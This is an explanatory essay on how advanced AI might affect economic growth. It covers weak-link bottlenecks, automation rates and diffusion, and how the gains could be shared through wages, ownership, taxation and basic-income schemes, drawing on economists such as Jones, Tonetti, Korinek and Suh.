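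Epoch AI knew of only one public analysis of this kind, Binder's study of energy in Part 4 of his series. He designed a solar power system that robots could build quickly, with panels that last one year instead of the usual 25. The system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, would take about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. When he also counts factories and delays, the shortest doubling time is about 16 days. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and it assumes abundant, capable robot labour.

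If the design works, something other than energy would prevent the economy from doubling within weeks. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which need longer supply chains and more complex manufacturing. His industry data can't show how much AI chips would slow growth, because an input-output table gives one average for all semiconductors, from the most advanced processors to the simple parts in a washing machine. A study of leading-edge chip production like the one Epoch AI proposes would be more informative.

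## Why might capable AI raise output slowly?

Binder's growth rates are for an economy in which robots and AI already do all the work. Until then, people will still perform some tasks. These can limit the output of all the tasks that depend on them, and a task that does so is called a weak link.

The economist Charles Jones uses the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate how one weak part can make a whole system fail, an example retold in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A failed rubber seal destroyed the shuttle in 1986, however well the other parts worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. US growth has stayed at about 2% a year.

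### A gain that stops

Suppose AI makes tasks that account for 30% of costs free, and the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest is 0.5. If A is the amount of work done on the AI tasks and L the amount done on the others, both starting at 1, the formula for substitution gives

Y = 1 / (0.3/A + 0.7/L)

As A grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output rises toward 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Spread over ten years, that 43% gain adds about 3.6 percentage points a year to growth. The added growth then ends, because a task that is already free can't get any cheaper.

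Most of the gain comes early, and a tenfold increase in A already raises output to 1.37. By then the AI tasks have fallen from 30% of costs to 4%, and the human tasks make up the rest. Improving AI further at the same tasks would add almost nothing, while doubling the output of the human tasks would nearly double total output.

Critics of AI forecasts often use a simpler calculation. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20% of the US and British economies, total output would rise by only 20%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and everything else fixed, it would rise by 11%, because the other 80% of the economy could not make full use of the extra output.

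But these calculations leave out what happens to displaced workers. Suppose the 30% of costs was all wages, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone else. Those tasks then get 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much labour, and output rises to 1.43 × 1.43, or 2.04, times its starting level. Over ten years, that is growth of 7.4% a year instead of 3.6%. The real figure is probably in between, since many programmers could not quickly become electricians or nurses.

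### Seventy years of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measure how automation has contributed to American growth. Their model gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Those estimates include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Data on computers also fit this assumption. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of business income paid for information technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

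Total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in capital and labour does not explain, grew by 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Machines' share of income averaged 35%, so this gap contributed about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than total productivity growth. Better human performance and all other factors together contributed roughly nothing. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every industry they studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

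In this model, replacing a worker with a machine brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If it improves 3.6% a year faster, after 20 years it does twice as much as the worker would for the same money. Growth therefore depends on continuing to move tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth.

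These results depend on an unusual measurement, in which Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. The estimated automated share for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation went half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement.

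They also simulated the future, with a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and firms automate more tasks. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. If the whole economy automates as fast as computer manufacturing did, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so other limits would take over first.

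The two simulations differ because of a feedback number similar to r for AI research. Roughly, it equals

(0.5 + x/(1 − s)) / 3

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, s is the elasticity between tasks, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in human work and 3 is the economy's current growth rate, both in percent. Growth eventually explodes if the result is above 1. With s at 0.3, it is about 1 when x is 1.7 and about 2 when x is 4. But if s were 0.5, even the slower rate of automation would give 1.3. The slow path therefore needs both slow automation and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another.

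### Bottleneck and accessory work

A task that only people can do doesn't necessarily hold back the economy. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work from accessory work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. Restrepo suggests it may include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and advancing science. Output can keep growing even if both the amount and the value of accessory work stay bounded. Crafts, fine dining and live performance may be accessory work.

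Restrepo assumes that every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit. He also assumes that AI could make up for the "human touch" of a therapist or nurse with enough extra compute, so the need for it does not prevent automation.

AI then eventually automates all bottleneck work. If AI specialised in some tasks and left others to people, as trading countries do, its part of the work would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size, and the shortage of human work would hold back output more and more. At some point it becomes worth using compute on the human tasks as well. After that, compute and people add to output separately. If compute does 100 units of work and people do 10, doubling the compute raises the total from 110 to 210. The fixed number of people no longer limits growth, and output grows about as fast as compute.

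Restrepo's model describes the distant future without giving a date. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* examines how physical tasks might delay that future. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, are often hard for machines, while calculation is hard for people and easy for machines. In the paper's numerical example, an hour of physical work needs 10 million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work. If compute grows about 22% a year, AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years but all the physical work only after 92 years.

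These times depend heavily on the inputs. If compute doubled every year instead, they would be about 3 and 27 years. The example also has only half a million workers, and a larger workforce would take longer to replace. Output could keep growing even if some essential physical task could never be automated. If cognitive and physical work each have a weight of one half and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, output grows by about 10% a year when compute grows by 22% a year. Growth stops only if the elasticity is below 1 and people can't get better at the task.

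### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capability is growing explosively but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. That rate would be well above Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation and close to the starting point of their fast one.

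Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, which most people would consider a huge change. Growth of 16.6% a year multiplies income by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30.

Moll has also put money on his view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side loses if US output per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump would not count. Moll and one partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At those odds, both sides would break even on average if the chance of such a year were 20%.

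Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows an explosion, but they argue that five conditions would all have to hold for one to happen.

To raise output quickly, AI must first automate work quickly throughout the economy. The speed of this automation is the rate x in Jones and Tonetti's feedback number. Rapid progress in programming is weak evidence of how soon AI will repair boilers. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry generalise from their own surroundings.

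For GDP to grow quickly, people must also keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, services that customers value for the human relationship, and scarce physical inputs as reasons why spending might go elsewhere. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by how much people spend on each. If 3% of spending goes to goods whose output doubles every year, and 97% goes to services that grow by 1% a year, GDP grows by only about 4%. Physical production could therefore expand at close to Binder's maximum rates while GDP grew at Moll and Imas's baseline. However, spending on machines would also have to stay small, because GDP includes investment. A government or company that bought robots on a vast scale would push GDP growth up.

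The third condition is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. Automation can remove the wages that workers would have spent, but the income goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend or invest it. A loss of investor confidence may be the greater danger to growth. The Korea Times predicts that the $2.4 trillion AI build-out, much of it funded by debt, will end in a market crash. A crash would delay new data centres and factories even if the technology kept improving.

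Moll and Imas's fourth condition is that AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value. Direct damage would have to be enormous to slow growth substantially. If the economy would otherwise grow by 15% a year, attacks would have to destroy about 4% of output in the first year, rising to 20% by the fifth, to hold growth to 10%. A serious attack is more likely to slow growth by leading firms or governments to restrict AI.

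The last condition, that AI automates research and that technology advances explosively, may not be necessary. In Trammell and Korinek's model, machines that can build more machines without workers produce rapid growth even if nobody invents anything new. Restrepo finds that when science is automated, output grows at the pace of compute rather than becoming infinite.

If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be about 17%. But they are related. AI good enough to automate most jobs quickly would probably also be good at research, and rapid growth would encourage investment. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance that all five held would be 70%. Moll and Imas's list shows ways growth could fall short, but its length alone is weak evidence that growth will.

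### When will the last weak links fall?

People who expect explosive growth usually accept the arithmetic of weak links and reply that AI will automate the weak-link tasks too. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. The model's rate of automation comes from decades in which each new machine did a few particular jobs. Anyone who expects a system that can learn almost any job will think this rate is far too low.

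How long automation takes depends heavily on its annual rate. If firms automate 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, automating half of them takes about 41 years. It takes about 16 years at 4.2%, the rate in computer manufacturing, and about three years at 20%. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads has risen far faster than any rate in Jones and Tonetti's data, but that figure covers supervised computer work at one company that builds AI.

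The final few tasks matter out of proportion to their number. The table extends the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5, to larger shares of the economy. It ignores physical limits, which would bind well before the largest figures.

| Share of original costs that AI makes free | Output if the amount of other work stays the same | Output if displaced workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
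| 30% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Automating 99% of work instead of 90% covers less than a tenth more of the original work but multiplies output at least tenfold. If workers did not move to other tasks, then with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution of 0.3, making 99% of the economy free would raise output only about sevenfold, so the last 1% would matter even more.

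Fast automation can also produce very high growth before it is complete. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated 50 to 70%. Epoch AI's researchers were surprised by how quickly explosive growth arose and how robust the finding was. Growth can be this fast even with weak links. In the earlier example, automating 30% of costs and moving the workers doubled output. Spread over ten years, this adds 7.4% a year, but over four years it adds about 20%. Such growth would end when the gain ran out, unless AI had automated the next group of tasks by then.

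Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Their argument depends on AI that can replace human labour broadly. Jones and Tonetti's model also leads to explosive growth under that condition. They simulated three endings, in which firms automate all tasks, leave 3% to people for ever, or get ever closer to full automation without reaching it. In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years and then diverge completely. Moll and Imas say that they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100. So most of the disagreement is about whether the last tasks holding back growth will be automated in the 2030s or much later.

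One reason to expect AI to automate the remaining tasks soon is that long jobs consist of shorter ones. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that even Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years proving Fermat's last theorem, probably worked through many intermediate results. An AI that could complete each stage and keep track of the whole might be able to do the work of any team over any length of time. If so, many of the remaining tasks could be automated at around the same time, once AI passed some level of ability.

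This argument is much stronger for work on a computer. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that most jobs involve acting in the physical world, and that people who predict explosive growth rarely explain in detail how AI would take them over. They generally expect AI researchers to solve robotics, which assumes progress in robotics depends more on intelligence than on practical experiments. Robot production would also have to grow. Even Denain and Rivière's more optimistic figure of 10 million humanoids a year by 2030 is small compared with a world workforce of more than 3 billion, although one robot might replace several people.

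### From capability to use

A task can also remain a weak link after AI becomes able to do it, because firms have not yet handed it over. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Methods can improve in months, but diffusion is slower because people, organisations and laws also have to change.

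Electricity is their main example. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. Large gains came decades later, after firms had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Firms had to learn what worked by trying different arrangements, so no inventor could have told them in advance.

Doubts about reliability also cause delay. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even small error rates add up over many steps. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step process without a mistake only about 61% of the time. A person then has to check the work, which limits how fast it gets done. A firm that is liable for an AI's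 mistakes may also want a person to approve every important decision, even if that person makes more mistakes than the AI.

Regulated industries face further delays. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says healthcare, banking, energy, pharmaceutical and manufacturing companies may have to overhaul their processes and satisfy privacy rules before they benefit from AI (The Decoder, *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take...*). He sees no sign yet that AI has raised profit margins outside the technology industry.

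The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay. Firms can start using AI on computers they already own, without rebuilding anything. A sufficiently capable system could join a company much as a new employee does, reading its documents and asking colleagues for help, and might redesign the company's processes. New firms could organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower competitors. This would work better in advertising than in medicine, where new firms need licences and the same rules apply to everyone. Moll and Imas argue that adding AI to the economy differs from adding a million new workers.

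AI use is growing quickly but remains far from universal. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites US Census Bureau data in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If adoption kept this pace and followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, half of American firms would use AI after about three and a half years and 90% after about nine. Reorganising a business around AI is also much harder than just using it.

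Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would predict this combination of fast adoption and slow benefits. But competition could also produce it, because firms that all adopt the same tool may have to pass the savings on to customers.

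Flat profits therefore don't prove that productivity is flat, and productivity statistics are also flawed. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* quotes Slok's remark that the payoff from AI "remains a forecast rather than an observation", and replies that the statistics count the hours people spend building free services but not the value users get from them. A free AI tutor may help millions of students and barely appear in GDP. This is a good reason to doubt that GDP measures all the benefits of AI, but it doesn't support predictions of 15% GDP growth.

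### Much more code, few more releases

In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). This happened even though software should be an easy case for diffusion. Programmers adopted AI early, few laws restrict how they use it, and they can distribute a finished program at almost no cost.

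A weak link could produce this gap. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and planning, review and testing take the other 64%. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 0.36/2.8 + 0.64, or 77%, of the original time, so a team can release 30% more software. Even instant coding would allow only 56% more. The 2.8 reflects the 180% increase, which is the top of a range, so the true share of coding may be different. If the typical team only doubled its coding, the same 30% gain would imply a share of 46%.

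Releases may also lag behind code output because of a delay. Teams may not have finished the projects they started, or may still be using review procedures designed for less code. In that case, releases should catch up among the teams that have used AI longest. If the weak link is permanent, those teams' releases should level off however much code they write. A company could test this by giving some teams AI tools for review and testing as well as for coding. If those teams released far more than teams with only the coding tools, that would show that firms can remove the weak link, and the gap between code output and releases would measure how long they take to do so.

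The flat downloads are harder to explain as a delay within software teams. Some of the extra code may be worth little, since AI tools can produce many small changes that nobody needs. Users also take time to discover new programs. But their time and attention are limited, and faster testing would not increase either. If releases keep rising while downloads stay flat, demand will have become the limit, as in Moll and Imas's second condition.

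Wages may also provide evidence. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay would have risen, and that it hasn't noticeably done so. This assumes that customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper. If they buy only a little more, total spending on programming falls as programmers become more productive, just as the share of income spent on computers fell while computing power soared. Flat pay could therefore mean that AI has barely raised programmers' productivity, or that it has raised it a lot but something else now limits the value of their work. The price of comparable software would help distinguish these explanations, because it should have dropped sharply only if productivity rose a lot.

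## What could keep abundance from being widely shared?

Like programmers, workers in general could produce far more and earn less in total. Most households live mainly on wages, so output could multiply while many people could afford little of it. How much of it they get depends on who owns the machines, who is allowed to use the best AI, which goods stay scarce, and what governments can tax and pay out.

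### How wages can fall while output soars

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into small tasks that differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them. As compute grows, machines can do more tasks, and people do the rest.

Scarce labour keeps wages up until only a few tasks still need people. Suppose an economy has eleven equally important tasks, ten machines and one worker, and a machine is as good as the worker at any task it can do. If machines can do eight of the tasks, the ten machines are spread across those eight, and the worker has to cover the other three. Labour is scarce, so the worker's wage is higher than the cost of renting a machine. If machines can do ten tasks, each task gets one machine or one worker, and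 the wage collapses to the cost of renting a machine, even though one task still needs a person.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to this economy, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Output and the wage both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
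| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Automation helps workers until machines can do about 70% of tasks, then starts to hurt them. With an elasticity of 0.2, Korinek and Suh find a steeper fall in wages, of about 85%, that starts when machines can do roughly 83% of tasks.

The number of machines is fixed in this example. In reality, automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, and the work that only humans can do becomes more valuable. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

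| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grows 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
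| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Rises as investment catches up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Their starting values imply a wage of 1.40 in the model's units, and the wage after the collapse is 0.50, a fall of 64%.

The same settings show how fast automation can go before it hurts workers. In the long run, wages grow 2% a year if firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and 18% a year if they automate 9%. Wage growth falls to 12% a year if firms automate 12% of the remaining tasks, and to zero if they automate 18% or more. Even for computer manufacturing, Jones and Tonetti estimated an automation rate of 4.2%, well below the 9% at which wages grow fastest. But the 9% figure assumes that capital can grow by 18% a year, which follows from values chosen for illustration. If capital grew more slowly, the safe pace of automation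 would also be lower.

A government could slow automation to protect wages. When Korinek and Suh model this policy in the baseline AGI scenario, automation doesn't need to be slowed until year 14. After that, slowing it keeps wages growing exponentially. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

One extension of the model makes the outlook for workers worse, and another improves it. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. If machines also automate research, better technology raises the productivity of both workers and machines, and wages can start growing again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not model them together. Their main scenarios hold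 general technology fixed, so workers may end up less poor than those scenarios suggest.

### Who owns the machines

In Korinek and Suh's main model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. When its wages collapse, its income from capital more than makes up for the loss, so nobody becomes poor. Falling wages cause poverty only if some people own little capital.

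Suppose 100 households each supply the same amount of work, and ten of them own all the machines. With the numbers from the first table, each of the other 90 households earns 4.7 and each owner receives about 30 when machines can do 70% of tasks. At full automation, the 90 earn 1 each and the owners receive 101 each. Average income rises by about half, from 7.2 to 11. If all the households owned equal shares of the machines, every household would gain.

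The most valuable assets may be scarce inputs rather than AI companies. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) argues that a firm whose production costs almost nothing may lose its profits to whoever owns the scarce input, such as a grid connection, a gas turbine or the metal gallium. China refines about 99% of gallium. Some of these advantages would be temporary. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first and ordinary returns once companies have built enough of it, though they warn that this may take a long time. The supply of land is fixed, so landowners could keep their advantage.

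### Access to the best models

People who own no AI can still gain from it through lower prices. Suppose an AI system can do £1,000 worth of legal work for £1 of compute. If one company controls the system and charges £900, the client gains £100. If several companies offer equally good systems, competition pushes the price towards £1 and the client gains nearly £1,000.

Competition also shrinks the profits that a government could tax to support people without work. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) examines how capable AI would have to be to fund a basic income if it replaced workers and no new jobs appeared. It recommends a larger public share of AI revenue and careful management of competition. Low prices are of limited help to people with no income, but high profits help the public only if the state can collect some of them. That is hard when the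 profits go abroad, as in the Transformation Economy scenario.

Wide access also gives more people the means to cause harm. If one user in ten million would attempt a mass-casualty attack, a system with 10,000 users would probably have no such attacker, but one with a billion users would have about 100. Defences that stopped 99% of those attempts would still let one through. Stopping 99% of online fraud would be a great success, but a single failure to stop an engineered pandemic could be catastrophic.

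Restricting access to powerful AI systems is also dangerous because the small group that has them could use them against everyone else, and outsiders would lack the tools to detect or resist this. Vetting users does not prevent abuse by the people who do the vetting. A government could also use restrictions against foreign rivals, as in the "Silicon blackmail" ending from the Centre for Future Generations.

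However, a company could offer tutoring, legal advice and medical help to everyone, and restrict only the skills that would do enormous damage if misused even once. This works better if the company keeps control of the model, because people who can download and modify it may be able to remove the restrictions. This approach also lets the company decide what counts as dangerous, so someone outside it needs the power to check its decisions.

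### Two futures designed for 2035

*AI Pathways*, from the nonprofit Foresight Institute, presents two scenarios meant to avoid both dangers. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers developed them through interviews with experts, including Korinek and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The institute offers them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems with limited ability to act on their own, aiming to gain many of the benefits expected from AGI without its risks. This requires narrow tools to be good enough for most of what people want, such as new medicines. Companies and states must also refrain from building autonomous agents, even though a rival with agents might work faster. In a comment under the Foresight Institute's launch post, the project team said experts saw Tool AI as a great solution but mostly an interim one,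 which would leave the option of building AGI later.

If people have to direct the tools, their labour stays scarce, and in Korinek and Suh's model that scarcity keeps wages up. In addition to wages, the pathway includes capital dividend funds, which would own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens. Poverty is still a problem in this future.

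The other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration of technology. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people and that no single organisation controls. For example, neighbourhoods run solar panels and batteries that earn money from the grid and keep working during a blackout. For this to work, defensive technology has to keep pace with the means of attack, and local systems have to be affordable. Affordability is hard to achieve, as a reader of the launch post pointed out, because batteries that could last for days are still very expensive.

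Petrini and Erkers identify "resilience inequality" as a problem for d/acc, since rich communities could afford good backup systems while poorer ones stayed exposed. Decentralising control doesn't equalise access, because a village may be free to build its own power system but lack the money. Public funds from the Tool AI pathway could pay for local defences, and the Future of Life Institute's podcast with Erkers discusses combining the two pathways.

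The forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions, open until 2030, about milestones in each pathway. The forecasts can indicate whether people expect the early steps to happen, but they can't establish that a pathway's benefits would be widely shared. The scenarios also run five years past 2030.

### Goods that stay scarce

AI can't make more beachfront or let everyone live on the best street, so workers could end up with less land even if their wages rise. Suppose AI multiplies output by 20 while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages still rise by two thirds, from 0.6 to 1.0 times the original output, so workers can buy more food, clothes and gadgets. But if everyone spends 5% of their income on land, its price rises 20-fold, and workers can afford only a twelfth as much of it as before.

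Human attention is also scarce, and its scarcity could support wages. In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), Imas argues that spending will shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides a good or service is part of its value, as with teachers, nurses, therapists, chefs and performers. Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making to cut costs, then decided that customers valued hospitality and began hiring more baristas per store.

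Imas bases his argument on how spending changes as people get richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, because people spent their extra income on other things. He cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much wider for entertainment, education and eating out.

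He also cites experimental evidence that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others could not have it. In a separate experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44% but of AI-generated work by only 21%. This suggests buyers will keep paying for human work that machines could imitate. But goods that people value because others can't have them can't be widely shared, so this demand may support incomes while doing little for abundance.

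Imas does not claim that labour will keep its present share of income. The economist Philip Trammell expects it to fall towards zero in the long run, and explains why in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with the strongest case against his own view. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machines matter far more here, since they can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1. Now keep L at 1 and let K grow. Human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People have so many machine-made goods by then that one more is worth almost nothing to them.

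Trammell replies that other things would stay valuable too. Minerals, historical artefacts and newly invented products are limited in supply. Armies, lawyers and advertisers compete against rivals, so each side may want more machines however many it already has. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. People also have limited time, so if machine-made entertainment became good enough, an evening watching human performers at a concert would mean giving up something better. Many people might not go even if the ticket were free.

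In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors keep creating new things to buy. What rich people buy today is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are equally rich. This objection is serious for Imas's long-run case but weaker for the next decade or two, because Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in relational sectors today, and customers may take a long time to prefer a machine to a nurse or a nursery teacher.

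### What the state can tax

A government can make up for lost wages if it can tax the income that replaces them. According to The Economist's *How to share the AI windfall* (2026), rich countries have mostly taxed work and consumption, and that model may collapse if AI advances as fast as its promoters expect.

Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income, which gives it 24 to spend on public services. AI then triples output to 300, but wages fall to 30, so workers' take-home pay drops from 42 to 21. Tax revenue rises to 49.5. After paying for the same public services, the government has 25.5 left, enough to replace the 21 that workers lost.

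If owners can move their profits abroad and the government collects only 5% of capital income, revenue rises from 20 to 22.5, so the government has only an extra 2.5 to replace the 21 that workers lost. The economy is equally rich in both cases, and the binding constraint is the state's ability to tax capital. Taxes on land or mineral deposits would be harder to escape because owners can't move those assets abroad.

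### Jobless prosperity

Even a government that can tax the owners may choose not to. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), Andrew Hall of Stanford University argues that voters shut out of a boom may stop it. They could demand bans on AI in some industries, require workers' consent before automation, or break up the largest AI companies. If they did, unequal distribution would also limit output.

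Rich and poor both suffer in a recession, and Hall says this helped make the New Deal possible. Rapid growth with mass unemployment has no precedent in modern American history. He compares it with the Industrial Revolution, when political institutions took most of a century to adjust.

Hall sees anxiety about AI but no backlash yet. In a Fox News poll from April 2026, at most 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue. He predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise could have changed the result in 2024. He admits the threshold is arbitrary and the estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as growth fell. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect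 unemployment of only about 6% even if AI advances rapidly. Hall also warns against confident predictions of this kind in Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution*, which looks back at a 1964 memorandum on the future.

OpenAI has suggested sharing the gains from AI through a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a robot tax, and Anthropic has floated compute taxes and sovereign wealth funds. Hall thinks these offers will fail because lasting social contracts come from bargaining between groups with real power. He would rather the companies published better data on job losses and committed to profit-sharing that starts automatically if unemployment reaches an agreed level.

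An automatic trigger is attractive because companies can accept it before anyone knows whether mass job losses will happen. But in Korinek and Suh's model, everyone keeps working while wages collapse, so a trigger based only on unemployment would never activate. The trigger should also track wages or the share of income that goes to workers.

Waiting for the affected groups to bargain is also risky. Workers have power partly because they can strike, and a strike achieves little once machines can do the work. They could still vote, but owners could use their growing wealth to influence elections. If a fair settlement needs two sides with real power, workers may be better able to negotiate one before most of the job losses than afterward.

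### Cash, services or shares

The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune, in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), that whether AI leads to catastrophe or wonderland depends on how society distributes the gains. If AI removes 40% of the work, two fifths of workers could lose their jobs, or everyone could work three days a week instead of five. Sharing the work prevents unemployment but doesn't protect hourly pay. If hourly pay also fell by 64%, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, a three-day week would pay about a fifth of what a five-day week pays now.

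Other remedies give people income or goods that don't depend on work. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares several, and each loosens a different constraint:

| Remedy | What it provides | Constraint it loosens | What could still bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Lack of wages | Ability to tax; supply of scarce goods |
| Universal basic services | Free essentials, including food and housing | Lack of money for those essentials | Ability to tax; the state's ability to supply them |
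| Universal basic capital | Shares that pay dividends | Concentrated ownership | People selling their shares; falling profits |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Assets that the government owns | Concentrated ownership; weak tax revenue | Political control of the fund |

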